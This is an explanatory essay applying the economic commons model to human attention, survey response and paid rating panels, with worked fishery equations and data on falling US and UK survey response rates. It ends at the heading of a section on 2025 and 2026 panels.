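# Do human preferences, attention and trust behave like a depletable commons?

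## The commons model and four tests for applying it to people

In economics, a commons is a resource that many people can use, that no one can easily stop others from using, and that shrinks when people take too much. Ocean fisheries are the usual example, along with groundwater and shared pasture. Economists have had a fairly simple mathematical model of how such resources run down since the 1950s, and the phrase "tragedy of the commons" made the idea famous in the late 1960s.

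People supply resources too. Survey researchers need strangers who will answer questions, and advertisers need attention. Companies that build AI systems need human feedback (people's ratings, comparisons and corrections, used to train or test those systems) and customers who trust the result. When fewer people answer surveys, or users stop reading their notifications, the cause may sometimes be that too many parties have drawn on the same supply, but other mechanisms produce much the same signs.

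### Hardin's pasture and the grid of goods

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the mechanism its best-known form in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from it, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. With ten equal herdsmen, he gains about 1 and loses 0.1, so he is better off adding the animal. Each herdsman reasons the same way about every further animal until the grass is gone, even if none of them is stupid or malicious.

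Hardin wrote the essay to argue for limits on human reproduction, and the pasture was an illustration. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, argues that this purpose led Hardin to misidentify the cause of the tragedy. Hardin blamed growing demand in a limited world, whereas fisheries economists had already traced the problem to the lack of exclusive rights. On their account, two rivals are enough to cause it, and a resource can lose most of its value to wasteful competition without physically running out.

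The model also faces a historical objection. Janssen, Smith-Heisters and colleagues (2019), in *‘Tragedy of the commons’ as conventional wisdom in sustainability education*, point out that every enduring commons has had rules, and that a resource without rules is better called "open access". Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons" in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

Two properties distinguish a commons from other goods. A good is rivalrous if what one user takes is no longer available to others, and it is excludable if someone can keep others from using it at reasonable cost. Together, these properties divide goods into four types.

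| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater | Private goods: food, clothing |
| Not rivalrous | Public goods: national defence, sunlight | Club goods: a theatre with empty seats |

According to Cole and McGinnis in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, Paul Samuelson separated private from public goods in 1954, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom completed the grid with common-pool resources in 1977. Cole and McGinnis call the fishery perhaps the clearest example of a common-pool resource, because the fish in the net are plainly distinct from the fish still swimming. They also insist on distinguishing the resource from the rules for managing it, so a fishery is a common-pool resource whether a village governs it or nobody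 does.

Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, stresses that the Ostroms treated both properties as matters of degree, and that a good's place in the grid depends on current technology and institutions. For example, an email inbox is open to every sender by default, but a good filter makes it much less open.

### How a stock runs down

The grid doesn't show change over time. Showing whether and how far a resource is running down requires a model of the stock (what exists at a moment) and the flow (what users take, or nature adds, per period). The standard one is the Gordon-Schaefer model, which combines the biologist M. B. Schaefer's account of fish populations with H. Scott Gordon's economics. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call overexploitation at sea reflects the fact that the fishery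 yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing.

Call the stock S. In each period it changes by

rS(1 − S/K) − H

where H is the total harvest, K is the carrying capacity (the stock that would exist if nobody fished) and r is the intrinsic growth rate, the pace at which a very small stock grows. Growth is slow when S is near zero, because there are few fish to breed, and slow again when S is near K, because there is no room. It peaks halfway. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, give the largest sustainable harvest as rK/4, at a stock of K/2.

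If K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, a stock of S = 500 grows by 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes per period, so users can take 100 tonnes every period without shrinking it. If they fish harder and remove 30% of the stock each period, the stock falls until growth equals harvest, when 0.4(1 − S/1,000) = 0.3, which gives S = 250. The harvest is then 30% of 250, or 75 tonnes, so they catch less than before despite working harder. Removing only 10% of the stock each period would also bring in 75 tonnes, from a stock of 750.

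Anyone judging by the size of the catch could easily miss the decline for some time. If fishing at the 30% rate starts from an untouched stock, the users land 300 tonnes in the first period, 210 in the second and about 172 in the third, and the catch stays above 100 tonnes for ten periods.

### Why separate users overshoot and a sole owner does not

Suppose that removing 1% of the stock each period costs as much as 2.5 tonnes of fish sell for, and that total effort currently removes 15%. The stock sits at 625 tonnes and the harvest is 93.75 tonnes per period. If a newcomer removes another 1%, the stock settles at 600 tonnes. The newcomer lands 6 tonnes per period and makes a profit equal to the value of 3.5 tonnes, while everyone else's harvest falls by 3.75 tonnes, to 90. The newcomer therefore has no financial reason to stay out, even though the group as a whole is slightly worse off.

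A sole owner, who controls all use of the resource, would count the 3.75 and stop at 15%. Under open access, people keep arriving until no profit is left, which in this example happens when effort reaches 30%. At that point, the effort costs exactly as much as the 75-tonne harvest is worth. *Bioeconomic Models*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), shows that open-access effort in this model is always twice the effort that maximises profit. Karpoff explains that restraint by one user doesn't help because that user cannot keep others from entering.

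Most real cases lie between one owner and an unlimited crowd. If each of N users chooses the effort that maximises its own long-run profit, given what the others do, together they remove 30% × N/(N + 1) of the stock.

| Separate users | Share of stock taken per period | Stock settles at | Harvest | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 625 | 94 | 56 |
| 2 | 20% | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 25% | 375 | 94 | 31 |
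| 9 | 27% | 325 | 88 | 20 |
| No limit | 30% | 250 | 75 | 0 |

When the number of users rises from one to five, the harvest barely changes, but nearly half the profit disappears. Each user's share of the damage shrinks as the number of users grows, but many small distortions still add up to a sizable one, as Dasgupta and colleagues note of herdsmen on a common.

Under open access, users add effort until another unit earns only what it costs, so a lower cost of effort leaves a smaller stock. Halving the cost in the example reduces the stock to 125, with a harvest of about 44. In these terms, software that lets one person send a million survey invitations drastically lowers the cost of effort. Using a different model, Dasgupta and colleagues find that an unmanaged commons survives, and its users even harvest at the collectively best rate, when users are few, or harvesting is expensive, relative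 to how productive the resource is. A fall in harvesting costs can then ruin the same commons even if no one's morals change.

A sole owner may also deplete the resource. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) traces this point to the economist Anthony Scott, who saw in 1955 that an owner who cares only about the current season will fish just as an open-access crowd does. The mathematician Colin Clark later showed that even a rational, forward-looking owner might exhaust a resource. If catching fish costs no more when they are scarce, the owner's best stock is the one where r(1 − 2S/K) equals the discount rate, the rate at which the owner marks down future income. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 20% per period, that stock is 250 tonnes, the same as under open access. If the rate is above 40%, the owner does best by catching every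 fish, provided the last ones still sell at a profit.

Conversely, separate users who care enough about the future can sustain a resource without an owner. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put groups of four AI agents in charge of households that drew on a shared energy reserve. The reserve regrew by the same logistic rule as the fish. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own electricity running. They preserved the reserve when total demand stayed within its fastest rate of renewal. When demand ran 20% above that rate, the average reserve fell below the level at which it regrew fastest within five to seven rounds. Yet the researchers calculated that self-interested users who valued each round at 95% of the one before would have sustained the reserve under the same conditions. The agents behaved like users who cared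 less about the future, and they reduced their own later supply.

### Four tests for human resources

To apply the commons model to people, we have to say what the stock is. Preference, attention and trust may well behave differently, so we define them separately. A preference is a person's ranking of options, as distinct from the answer or click that reveals it. Attention is the time and mental effort that someone gives to one thing and so cannot give to another at that moment. Trust is willingness to rely on another party without checking, and it is warranted only if that party is reliable. In the fishery's terms, a completed questionnaire is the catch, and the willingness to fill in the next one is the pool.

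Attention passes the first test, rivalry, because ten minutes spent on one company's survey are unavailable to anyone else. But people get new minutes each day, however they spent the last day's. Attention is depletable only if using it today leaves less for somebody tomorrow. The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that sends extra requests to a randomly chosen group and then has an unrelated party approach everyone. If the first group refuses the unrelated party more often, the two parties are drawing on one pool.

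Excludability works differently with people than with fish, because people can refuse. Someone who hangs up has excluded the caller, though the call is still annoying. A company that alone decides who may message its users is closer to a sole owner of a fishery than to one of many boats. If its users wear out anyway, a short planning horizon, of the kind Scott described, explains this better than competition between senders does.

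Regeneration is the speed at which a reduced stock recovers when users take less. In the worked example, if all fishing stops at 250 tonnes, the stock passes 500 within three periods. With r at 0.04 instead of 0.4, the same recovery takes nearly thirty periods, and the largest sustainable harvest drops from 100 tonnes to 10. The practical importance of depletion therefore depends on the recovery rate, so researchers need to measure how quickly people recover from requests as well as whether they tire of them.

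The test of who bears the harm has no real counterpart on the pasture, where Hardin's herdsmen injure one another and the grass has no interests. When people are the resource, they do have interests, and one more request may harm the person who receives it, the next researcher who meets a refusal, or a public that relies on official statistics. Each of these is an externality, meaning a harm that falls on someone other than the party causing it. These harms need not rise and fall together. People can be content while the stock they belong to shrinks, or suffer from a practice that depletes nothing.

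### Three other models that produce similar symptoms

Fisheries scientists often have to infer the size of a stock from the catch per unit of effort. FAO warns that this measure is not always unbiased, and that the effects of fishing are difficult to distinguish from natural fluctuation. A survey's response rate, the share of eligible people or households asked who complete it, is a similar measure, and it can fall for reasons other than overuse. Hardin's essay also applies the single term "commons" to depletion and to two other processes, crowding and pollution.

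Congestion means that too many users at once get in each other's way, with no lasting loss once they leave. Hardin describes how Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its parking meters one December so that Christmas shoppers could park free. He treats this as a return to the commons. The spaces were scarce and unrationed, but heavy use in December left no fewer of them in January. Similarly, an expert who gets forty requests in one week may turn down thirty-five for lack of time without any loss of goodwill. The standard vocabulary adds to the confusion between congestion and depletion, as Cole and McGinnis remark that most economists would loosely call common-pool resources "congestible public goods". The two can be told apart by reducing the load, because a congested resource recovers at once, while a depleted one recovers at a pace set by r.

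Polluters damage a commons by what they put into it. Hardin calls this the commons problem in reverse, with examples ranging from sewage to "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs". Someone who has stopped opening email after a hundred scams has learned that the inbox is mostly rubbish, rather than run out of attention. The test is to vary quality while holding volume constant. If the number of surveys wears people out, better surveys will wear them out too (perhaps more slowly), but if the trouble is junk, removing it should bring them back. Dasgupta and colleagues see no reason to analyse depletion and pollution differently, since one can treat clean water as a stock and each discharge as a withdrawal. They are right about the equations, but the equations don't settle whether a regulator should limit how many messages people receive or what the messages contain.

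The last rival to the commons model is a stock that grows with use, as a muscle or a second language does, and as some writers believe trust does. It declines when people use it too little. Recent writing on AI contains good examples, though it uses the language of the commons. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) examines a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people add to shared knowledge as a by-product of working problems out for themselves. In the paper's simplified version, next period's stock is (1 − δ)G + λe, where G is today's knowledge, δ the share that fades each period, e people's effort and λ the rate at which effort adds to the stock. If 10% fades each period and effort adds 50 units, the stock settles at 500. If AI answers lead people to halve their effort, it falls to 250. The overfished sea in the worked example also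 held 250, but because of overuse.

The evidence for such a decline is partial so far. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but they add that the same reasoning may have moved to private venues. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies the commons idea to professional expertise and predicts, rather than documents, its depletion. In Lovett's account, firms face the incentive Hardin described, since a firm that replaces its junior staff with AI keeps the whole saving but shares the later shortage of experts with the rest of its profession. But the expertise declines because fewer people get to practise it, so leaving the experts alone would not restore it.

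## Household surveys: is the willingness to answer being used up?

Survey researchers have applied the fishery model to people. Early surveys regularly got answers from nearly everyone they approached, but telephone surveys in the United States now regularly get answers from fewer than one person in ten. Leeper (2019), in *Where Have the Respondents Gone?*, suggested that researchers may have used up people's willingness to respond. Almost all earlier work had treated a refusal as a matter between one person and one survey. Leeper proposed treating surveys as users of a single common-pool resource, which they can overuse.

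### Leeper's argument

A research team can raise its response rate and fill its sample by approaching more people and sending more reminders. The team is in the same position as Hardin's herdsmen, because it keeps all the resulting data, but if people become less willing to answer, most of the harm falls on other teams. Leeper did not test this directly. The paper uses the United States to show how large the total demand on respondents might be, and it draws on research about other commons to consider how survey organisations might govern theirs.

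It is hard for one research group to keep others from drawing on the public's willingness to answer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), for example, describes recruiting people from a US Postal Service address list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. A household can throw the letter away, but Pew cannot stop another pollster from writing to the same address. Rules on survey burden direct federal agencies to ask less of the public, but they don't stop a bank from asking customers for a rating after every phone call.

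Rivalry is harder to establish, because it depends on whether one request makes people less likely to answer the next. To test this, a researcher has to know which people other surveys have already approached, including those who then refused the new survey. Survey organisations seldom have that information.

### How far response has fallen

The best-documented American series comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). *More than Missing Data*, an analysis by Miller and Pitts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that the response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, or just over one percentage point a year. The rate dropped to about 70% early in the pandemic, recovered to 79% by September 2020, and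 then fell by more than two points a year.

In November 2025, just after a long federal government shutdown, the rate fell to 64%, which Rodgers, in *A Missing Piece*, describes as a new low. By February 2026 it was about 66%, three points below its September 2025 level. That spring, the Roosevelt Institute's *Thinking Longer Term While We Wait for News* (2026) still described responses since the shutdown as the lowest ever.

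The response rate for the Labour Force Survey (LFS), the UK's equivalent of the CPS, fell much further. *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026) puts it at 47.6% in the summer of 2013 and 14.6% a decade later. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* gives slightly different figures, 39% in 2019 and 13% in 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported a rate of 25.1% for Great Britain in the first quarter of 2026.

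| | US Current Population Survey | UK Labour Force Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% | 48% |
| 2019 or early 2020 | 82% | 39% |
| Low point by early 2026 | 64% (November 2025) | 13–15% (2023) |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 66% (February) | 25% |

The British recovery looks stronger in the total number of answers than in the number per household approached, which is still well below its old level. ONS (2026) had 80,078 people in its dataset for the first quarter of 2026, against about 44,000 at the low point in 2023 and about 84,000 at the end of 2019. These totals include people whose answers ONS carried forward from an earlier interview. *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (News Anyway, 2026) gives a figure of 80,271 for the quarter to September 2026. The total recovered partly because ONS raised its incentives, added interviewers and enlarged the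 sample, much as a fishery's catch can recover because the boats work harder.

A high response rate can leave out refusals that happened earlier. In February 2026, Pew Research Center offered members of its standing panel $5 to $15 to complete a survey, and 87% of those invited did. The rate was 3% after including everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

### The Census Bureau's near-experiment

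None of these trends shows that survey requests cause refusals. The most direct evidence on that comes from *Survey Fatigue and Declining Response Rates* (Eggleston, 2022). Eggleston, an economist at the Census Bureau, examined whether households that had recently received one of the bureau's surveys were less likely to respond to the 2020 Census without a visit from an interviewer.

The earlier survey, the American Community Survey (ACS), goes to 3.5 million households a year. Both operations use the same master list of addresses, so Eggleston could link them and see what happened at each address, whether or not anyone there had answered the ACS. The data covered 127 million households. Linking the records solves the information problem described above. It also avoids comparing people who like surveys with people who don't, because the bureau chose whom to approach.

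Its choice was random only within each area. The bureau samples some places more heavily than others, depending on their population and on how many residents it expects to respond, so a simple national comparison could mistake a difference between neighbourhoods for an effect of the survey. Eggleston therefore estimated

Y = Σ βₘSₘ + α + u

where Y is 1 if the household responded to the census on its own and 0 if not. Each Sₘ is 1 if the bureau had sampled the household for the ACS in month m, with one such term for every month from 2015 to 2019. The term α is a separate constant for each census block (a "block fixed effect"), and u is whatever remains unexplained. The constant absorbs everything that the households on a block have in common, so βₘ compares a sampled household with its own neighbours.

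Households sampled for the ACS in December 2019 had a self-response rate 15.1 percentage points lower than comparable households with no recent ACS request. For those sampled in January 2019, the gap was 1.5 points. The effect also appeared within individual states, including Virginia, where households sampled in the last three months of 2019 had a self-response rate 12 points lower.

The December effect is surprisingly large for a single survey, though it involved few households. If the ACS sample is spread evenly over the year, about 290,000 addresses entered it that December, and 15.1% of them is about 44,000. The bureau would have had to reach those households in some other way, but they were a tiny part of the census.

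### How fast would willingness recover?

The two figures also give a rough estimate of how fast willingness to answer regenerates. Suppose the effect of a request shrinks by the same percentage every month. A fall from 15.1 points to 1.5 is a factor of about ten, or 3.3 halvings. The two groups entered the sample eleven months apart, so each halving takes 11 ÷ 3.3, or about 3.3 months. In the logistic model, a fish stock close to its carrying capacity recovers in the same way, and this half-life corresponds to a growth rate r of about 0.21 per month.

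The calculation doesn't show that recovery is exponential, because two points are too few to test the shape of the curve. It also compares different households at one moment instead of following the same households as they recover. ACS households have three months to respond, so the December group had received requests until shortly before the census began, and part of their reluctance may have come from this overlap. The half-life is useful mainly for working out what this kind of fatigue could and could not explain.

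On these assumptions, one such request a year would keep a household's response rate about six points lower on average than if nobody had asked. The ACS reaches fewer than 3% of households annually, so it alone would reduce the national average by less than 0.2 points. To produce the whole 26-point fall in the CPS response rate between 2013 and November 2025, the average household would have to receive about four more requests a year than in 2013, each as damaging as the ACS. That is conceivable, given how many organisations send questionnaires, but a marketing survey deleted in two seconds probably does less harm than months of official letters.

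Fast recovery creates another difficulty for Leeper's account. If the number of requests rose and then stayed level, response rates would settle at a new, lower level within about a year. The account can explain a decline of more than a decade only if requests kept increasing or the damage lasted much longer than Eggleston's figures imply.

### Fatigue or confusion

Eggleston offers a rival explanation, "survey confusion". The ACS and the census come from the same bureau in similar envelopes, so somebody who dealt with one in January may assume that a letter in March is about the same thing. Eggleston cites a 2021 study by Stein and colleagues in which only about half of respondents remembered that the ACS mailings distinguished that survey from the census. Confusion, unlike fatigue, shouldn't make people less willing to answer surveys from a university or a newspaper. It would also fade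 as people forgot the earlier letter, so it could produce the same pattern of recovery.

As a check, Eggleston repeated the analysis with the CPS, which had no option to fill in a form alone, so interviewers contacted households from the start. The results were similar. This makes it less likely that lookalike envelopes fully explain the results, but someone who has just spoken to a Census Bureau interviewer might still think they have already answered the census. Some CPS households also had further interviews in early 2020, at the same time as the Bureau was asking them to respond to the census.

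The study is also limited in a more basic way as evidence about a commons, because the Census Bureau ran all three surveys. When its ACS letter led someone not to answer the census, the bureau bore the loss itself, as the sole owner of a resource would. Leeper's argument depends on one organisation's requests reducing responses to another's, and the study included no unrelated pollster. Eggleston says the effect might carry over to surveys from outside government if the cause is fatigue, but is less likely to if the cause is confusion.

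Earlier research is inconclusive. In Eggleston's review, Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer (2004) found in an experiment on college students that earlier surveys reduced response to later ones, and Baumgardner (2013) found that response to the American Community Survey fell after the 2010 Census. But McCarthy, Beckler and Qualey (2006) mostly found no such effect among people surveyed by the US Department of Agriculture. Eggleston notes that there are few studies and some have small samples.

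### Do people recover when surveys leave them alone?

If surveys use up willingness and time restores it, households that get a longer rest should respond at higher rates. Sinibaldi and Örn Karlsson (2016), also in Eggleston's review, found that the length of the rest period mostly had no effect in Icelandic surveys. There may have been no fatigue to recover from, or most people may have recovered before even the shorter rest ended. With a half-life of 3.3 months, a 15-point effect would shrink to 2.8 points after eight months and 1.2 points after twelve, and a small survey could easily miss a difference of 1.6 points.

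The CPS provides a larger test. It interviews a household for four months in a row, leaves it alone for eight months and then interviews it for another four. Miller and Pitts found no statistical difference in response between the two rounds, either from 2012 to February 2020 or from September 2020 to September 2025. If four interviews lowered response as much as one ACS request, and recovery took as long as the half-life implies, response should have been nearly three points lower at the start of the second round. With so many households over so many years, a gap of that size would probably have shown up. The comparison counts against lasting fatigue, though not against fatigue that wears off within a few months.

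The response rate is usually lowest in the first and fifth interviews, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, rather than falling from month to month within a round. This is probably because interviewers generally conduct those two in person, and may find nobody at home or struggle to build rapport. They conduct most of the others by telephone, with people who already know what the call is about. That familiarity seems to at least offset the harm from repeated requests.

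British households behave differently. The LFS interviews each household five times at three-month intervals. In early 2026, the response rate fell from 33.4% at the first interview to 20.7% at the fifth, while outright refusals rose from 33% to 49% of eligible households. This looks more like fatigue, but ONS had also stopped contacting some households. Until December 2025, it recorded households that had failed to respond twice in a row as refusals and did not try them at the next interview, so a household that said no once could remain a refusal without being asked again.

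The US government shutdown of 2025 provides an imperfect test of depletion. It lasted from 1 October to 12 November, and the CPS conducted no interviews for October. If interviewing depletes willingness to answer, the month off should have raised the response rate, but the rate fell by almost five percentage points between September and November.

That result is less damaging to the fatigue hypothesis than it seems, because November was unusual in other ways. Contacts at the Census Bureau told Miller and Pitts that the bureau had sent no advance letters. Many households due for their first interview in October first met an interviewer in November. Rodgers adds that the bureau extended its fieldwork into Thanksgiving week, when many people are travelling or busy. The pause also gave the public no rest from other surveys, and households that had not yet joined the CPS had no CPS interviews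 to recover from.

The bureau returned to its normal procedures in December, yet households that joined after the shutdown kept responding less than expected. Miller and Pitts compared 13 response rates for these newcomers with the earlier trend and found 12 below it, though not all of the gaps were statistically significant. Households that had joined before the shutdown were mostly at or above trend, which is why the overall rate looked normal by February. Relief from survey fatigue during the month off doesn't fully explain their stronger response, because much of it came from households in their second round, most of which had the usual eight-month break anyway. The people who had given the most interviews were responding better than those who had given none, so something other than CPS interviews must have put off the newcomers.

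In Britain, ONS approached more households between 2023 and 2026 and still got a higher share of them to respond. The survey is too small to exhaust the British public, so we can learn little about depletion from the larger sample. The incentives and extra interviewers are more informative, since they show that much of the lost response could still be recovered with payment and persistence.

### Other reasons for not answering

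BLS attributes nonresponse in the CPS mainly to privacy concerns, difficulty making contact and people being unavailable, and says interviewers have found it harder in recent years to reach people both in person and by telephone. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) reports the same difficulty at the bureau, which now needs more contacts to reach its desired sample size. Refusal is the larger problem in Britain, where outright refusals made up 62.8% of unsuccessful cases in early 2026 and failures to make contact 15.3%, according to ONS. At the first interview, before refusals accumulate over repeated interviews, the two were closer, at 33% and 24% of households.

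Difficulty making contact is only partly a rival to Leeper's explanation. People may be out more or live behind a locked lobby, but they may also have stopped answering the phone because too many organisations ring them. Scam calls could have the same effect and would also show up in the statistics as failed contacts, but they would be pollution of the telephone, not overuse of people's goodwill towards surveys. BLS does not list scam calls among its main reasons for the decline. Neither does Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, which lists difficulty of contact, the time a survey takes and worries about privacy. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline scam calls explain.

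Distrust may also make people less willing to answer. Brookings suggests that some people may fear that the government will use their answers against them. *Survey Climate and Trust in Scientific Surveys* (Silber, Langfeldt and colleagues, 2025) cites German research that links lower willingness to participate with declining trust in institutions and weaker civic engagement. It also describes Klingwort and Toepoel's analysis of German crime surveys, in which universities tended to get higher response rates than government ministries. People seem to care who is asking, which general survey fatigue wouldn't predict, because tired respondents have no particular reason to favor universities.

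The British evidence on trust appears to point the other way. Maslovskaya and Bianchi, whose work Silber and colleagues also summarise, found that trust in official statistics rose between 2014 and 2021, a period that overlaps with the steep fall in LFS response. Part of that increase may not be real, because the researchers measured trust with a survey. If distrustful people had stopped taking part, the remaining respondents would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

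A change in the population might also explain the decline, if younger generations or recent immigrants answer less than the people they replace. Lundmark and Backström tested this in Sweden using surveys from 1993 to 2023 and official registers, which cover people whether or not they respond. According to Silber and colleagues, neither generational replacement nor immigration accounted for the increase in nonresponse, so Lundmark and Backström concluded that the main cause was a decline in willingness. This is good evidence that the decline in willingness Leeper wanted to explain is real. But they inferred it by ruling out alternatives and did not count how many requests each Swede had received, so overuse, distrust and concern about privacy could all still be responsible.

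### When a low response rate matters

Depletion can make surveys more expensive without making their results wrong. For a simple average, the error from nonresponse is

(1 − R) × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

where R is the response rate. Imagine a survey with a 90% response rate in which 62% of respondents have a job but only 52% of nonrespondents do. It overstates employment by 0.1 × 10, or one percentage point. Another survey gets only 64% to respond, but 61% of its nonrespondents have jobs. It overstates employment by 0.36 × 1, or about a third of a point. The second survey is more accurate despite losing more than three times as many people. BLS accordingly warns that response rates are a poor guide to nonresponse bias.

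British payroll data show that the bias can change direction. ONS linked survey responses to tax records and found that the LFS underrepresented employees in 2019, overrepresented them from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then underrepresented them again. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that adjusting for this would raise the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. The adjustment made little difference in 2025, and it affected unemployment much less than employment throughout. ONS treats the work as a proof of concept and has not revised its official figures.

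In the United States, the damage depends on the statistic. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), from the congressional watchdog, reports that studies by agency staff found that lower response had limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey's jobs data. But the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2025) says that nonresponse has biased the income and poverty estimates from the CPS's annual supplement. Brookings describes a study using linked tax data that found no such bias before the pandemic but an upward bias in income since 2020. By September 2026 the problem had lasted six years, according to Newsroom America. The income bias appeared while the response rate was still above 60%, although Brookings also cites an estimate that bias may not appear until response falls below 30%. The formula contains no such threshold.

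Misreporting may be a larger problem for household surveys than nonresponse. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared CPS answers with administrative records for eighteen measures of income and benefits over more than two decades. For nearly half of these measures, the total bias exceeded 40%. Most of the bias came from respondents who failed to report money they had received, so persuading more people to answer would help less than getting better answers from those who already do. Overuse could also contribute to this error if exhausted respondents answer carelessly, but the study does not link misreporting to the number of surveys people receive.

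A smaller sample reduces precision, even when the people who drop out are no different from those who stay. If a survey approaches the same number of households, a fall in response from 90% to 64% widens the margin of error by about 19%. Miller and Pitts cite an estimate that the CPS now needs two months of data to measure unemployment as precisely as one month did when response exceeded 90%. They also cite a study in which people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to miss later interviews, which could make unemployment look lower than it is.

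A survey's recovery can also distort its figures, because if it starts to reach different people it may record a change that never happened. In October 2026, ONS said improvements to the LFS had probably raised its recent estimates of employment growth. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. ONS has since said it will not try to regain the official accreditation that the LFS lost in 2024, and will concentrate on a replacement survey.

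## Paid panels and human feedback for AI

Unlike household surveys, which depend on unpaid strangers, online panels pay people who have signed up to answer, often for tasks that take a few minutes. Psychologists have recruited from panels for well over a decade, and AI companies now use them to have people compare and rate their models' answers. Panels are a good place to look for overuse because many customers may be hiring the same people. Panels also record who did which task, information that household pollsters usually lack.

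### How ratings train and test AI models

In the most common task, a worker reads a question and two answers from an AI model and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and fits a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so if A scores one point more than B, the developer expects people to choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

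People's comparisons are also used to rank finished models. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) describes a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company with a large online panel. Nearly 27,000 people chatted with 29 models and made over 100,000 comparisons.

Comparing two answers seems to work better than marking answers against an expert's checklist. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that people identified differences in quality more accurately and faster by comparing. Even so, they picked the answer meant to be better only 66.9% of the time. If three people with that accuracy judged independently and the majority decided, they would pick it about 74% of the time. Developers therefore have reason to buy several judgements of each pair, which multiplies the number of people they need.

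AI developers and academic researchers both hire from Prolific, where participants completed over 380,000 studies and tasks in 2025. It is less clear how often the two groups hire the same people. Some of the AI work goes to specialists. In April, Osbourne (2026) said in *What's New*, a series of company updates, that over 13,000 of more than 245,000 active participants had passed an assessment for evaluating AI.

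### Counting the workers

Ecologists can estimate how many fish a lake holds without catching them all. They catch and mark n₁ fish, put them back, and later catch n₂ more. If m fish in the second catch carry a mark, then marked fish make up about m/n₂ of the lake, so the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This method, capture-recapture, also works on panels, where worker ID numbers serve as the marks. Suppose two studies each recruit 500 people, and 34 people take part in both. Then 6.8% of the second sample was also in the first, and the pool holds about 500 × 500 ÷ 34, or 7,350 people.

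Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, applied a more elaborate version, which allows for people joining and leaving, to Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They combined the records of seven laboratories and found that a typical one could reach only about 7,300 workers in any quarter, at a time when Amazon advertised 500,000. About 26% of the pool left each quarter and were replaced by roughly 1,900 newcomers. At that rate, half the workers had gone within about seven months.

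Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, reached a very different total, concluding that MTurk had well over 100,000 workers. They based this on a 30-second survey, posted every fifteen minutes for 28 months, that paid five cents per response.

| | Stewart and colleagues | Difallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2012 to March 2015 | March 2015 to July 2017 |
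| Workers observed | 33,408 | 39,461 |
| Estimated pool | 7,300 per laboratory in any quarter | 178,800 over the whole period (at least 97,579) |
| Time for half to leave | About 7 months | 404 days |

The two datasets differ less than their totals do. When Difallah and colleagues assumed, as in the simple formula, that every worker was equally likely to take part, they estimated about 12,000 workers. The assumption fails because some people take nearly every task and others hardly any. For example, a platform might have 1,000 keen workers, who each have a 45% chance of joining any given study, and 9,000 occasional ones, who each have a 5% chance. Each study would then get about 450 of each kind. Two studies would have about 225 people in common, nearly all of them keen, and the formula would give 900 × 900 ÷ 225 = 3,600 workers instead of 10,000. Stewart and colleagues' result barely changed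 when they left out the most frequent participants, but Difallah and colleagues reply that the remaining workers still differ too much for the formula to work.

The number of workers counted also depends on how long the count lasts. If half the workers leave every 404 days and newcomers replace them, a platform with a steady 72,000 workers would have about 178,800 pass through it in 28 months. Even 72,000 is about ten times the number Stewart and colleagues found for a single laboratory.

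Most of these people hardly ever worked, though, so the large total is only weak evidence against overuse. Difallah and colleagues calculate that only about 2,450 were available at any given time. Laboratories that posted studies would mostly get the same active workers.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

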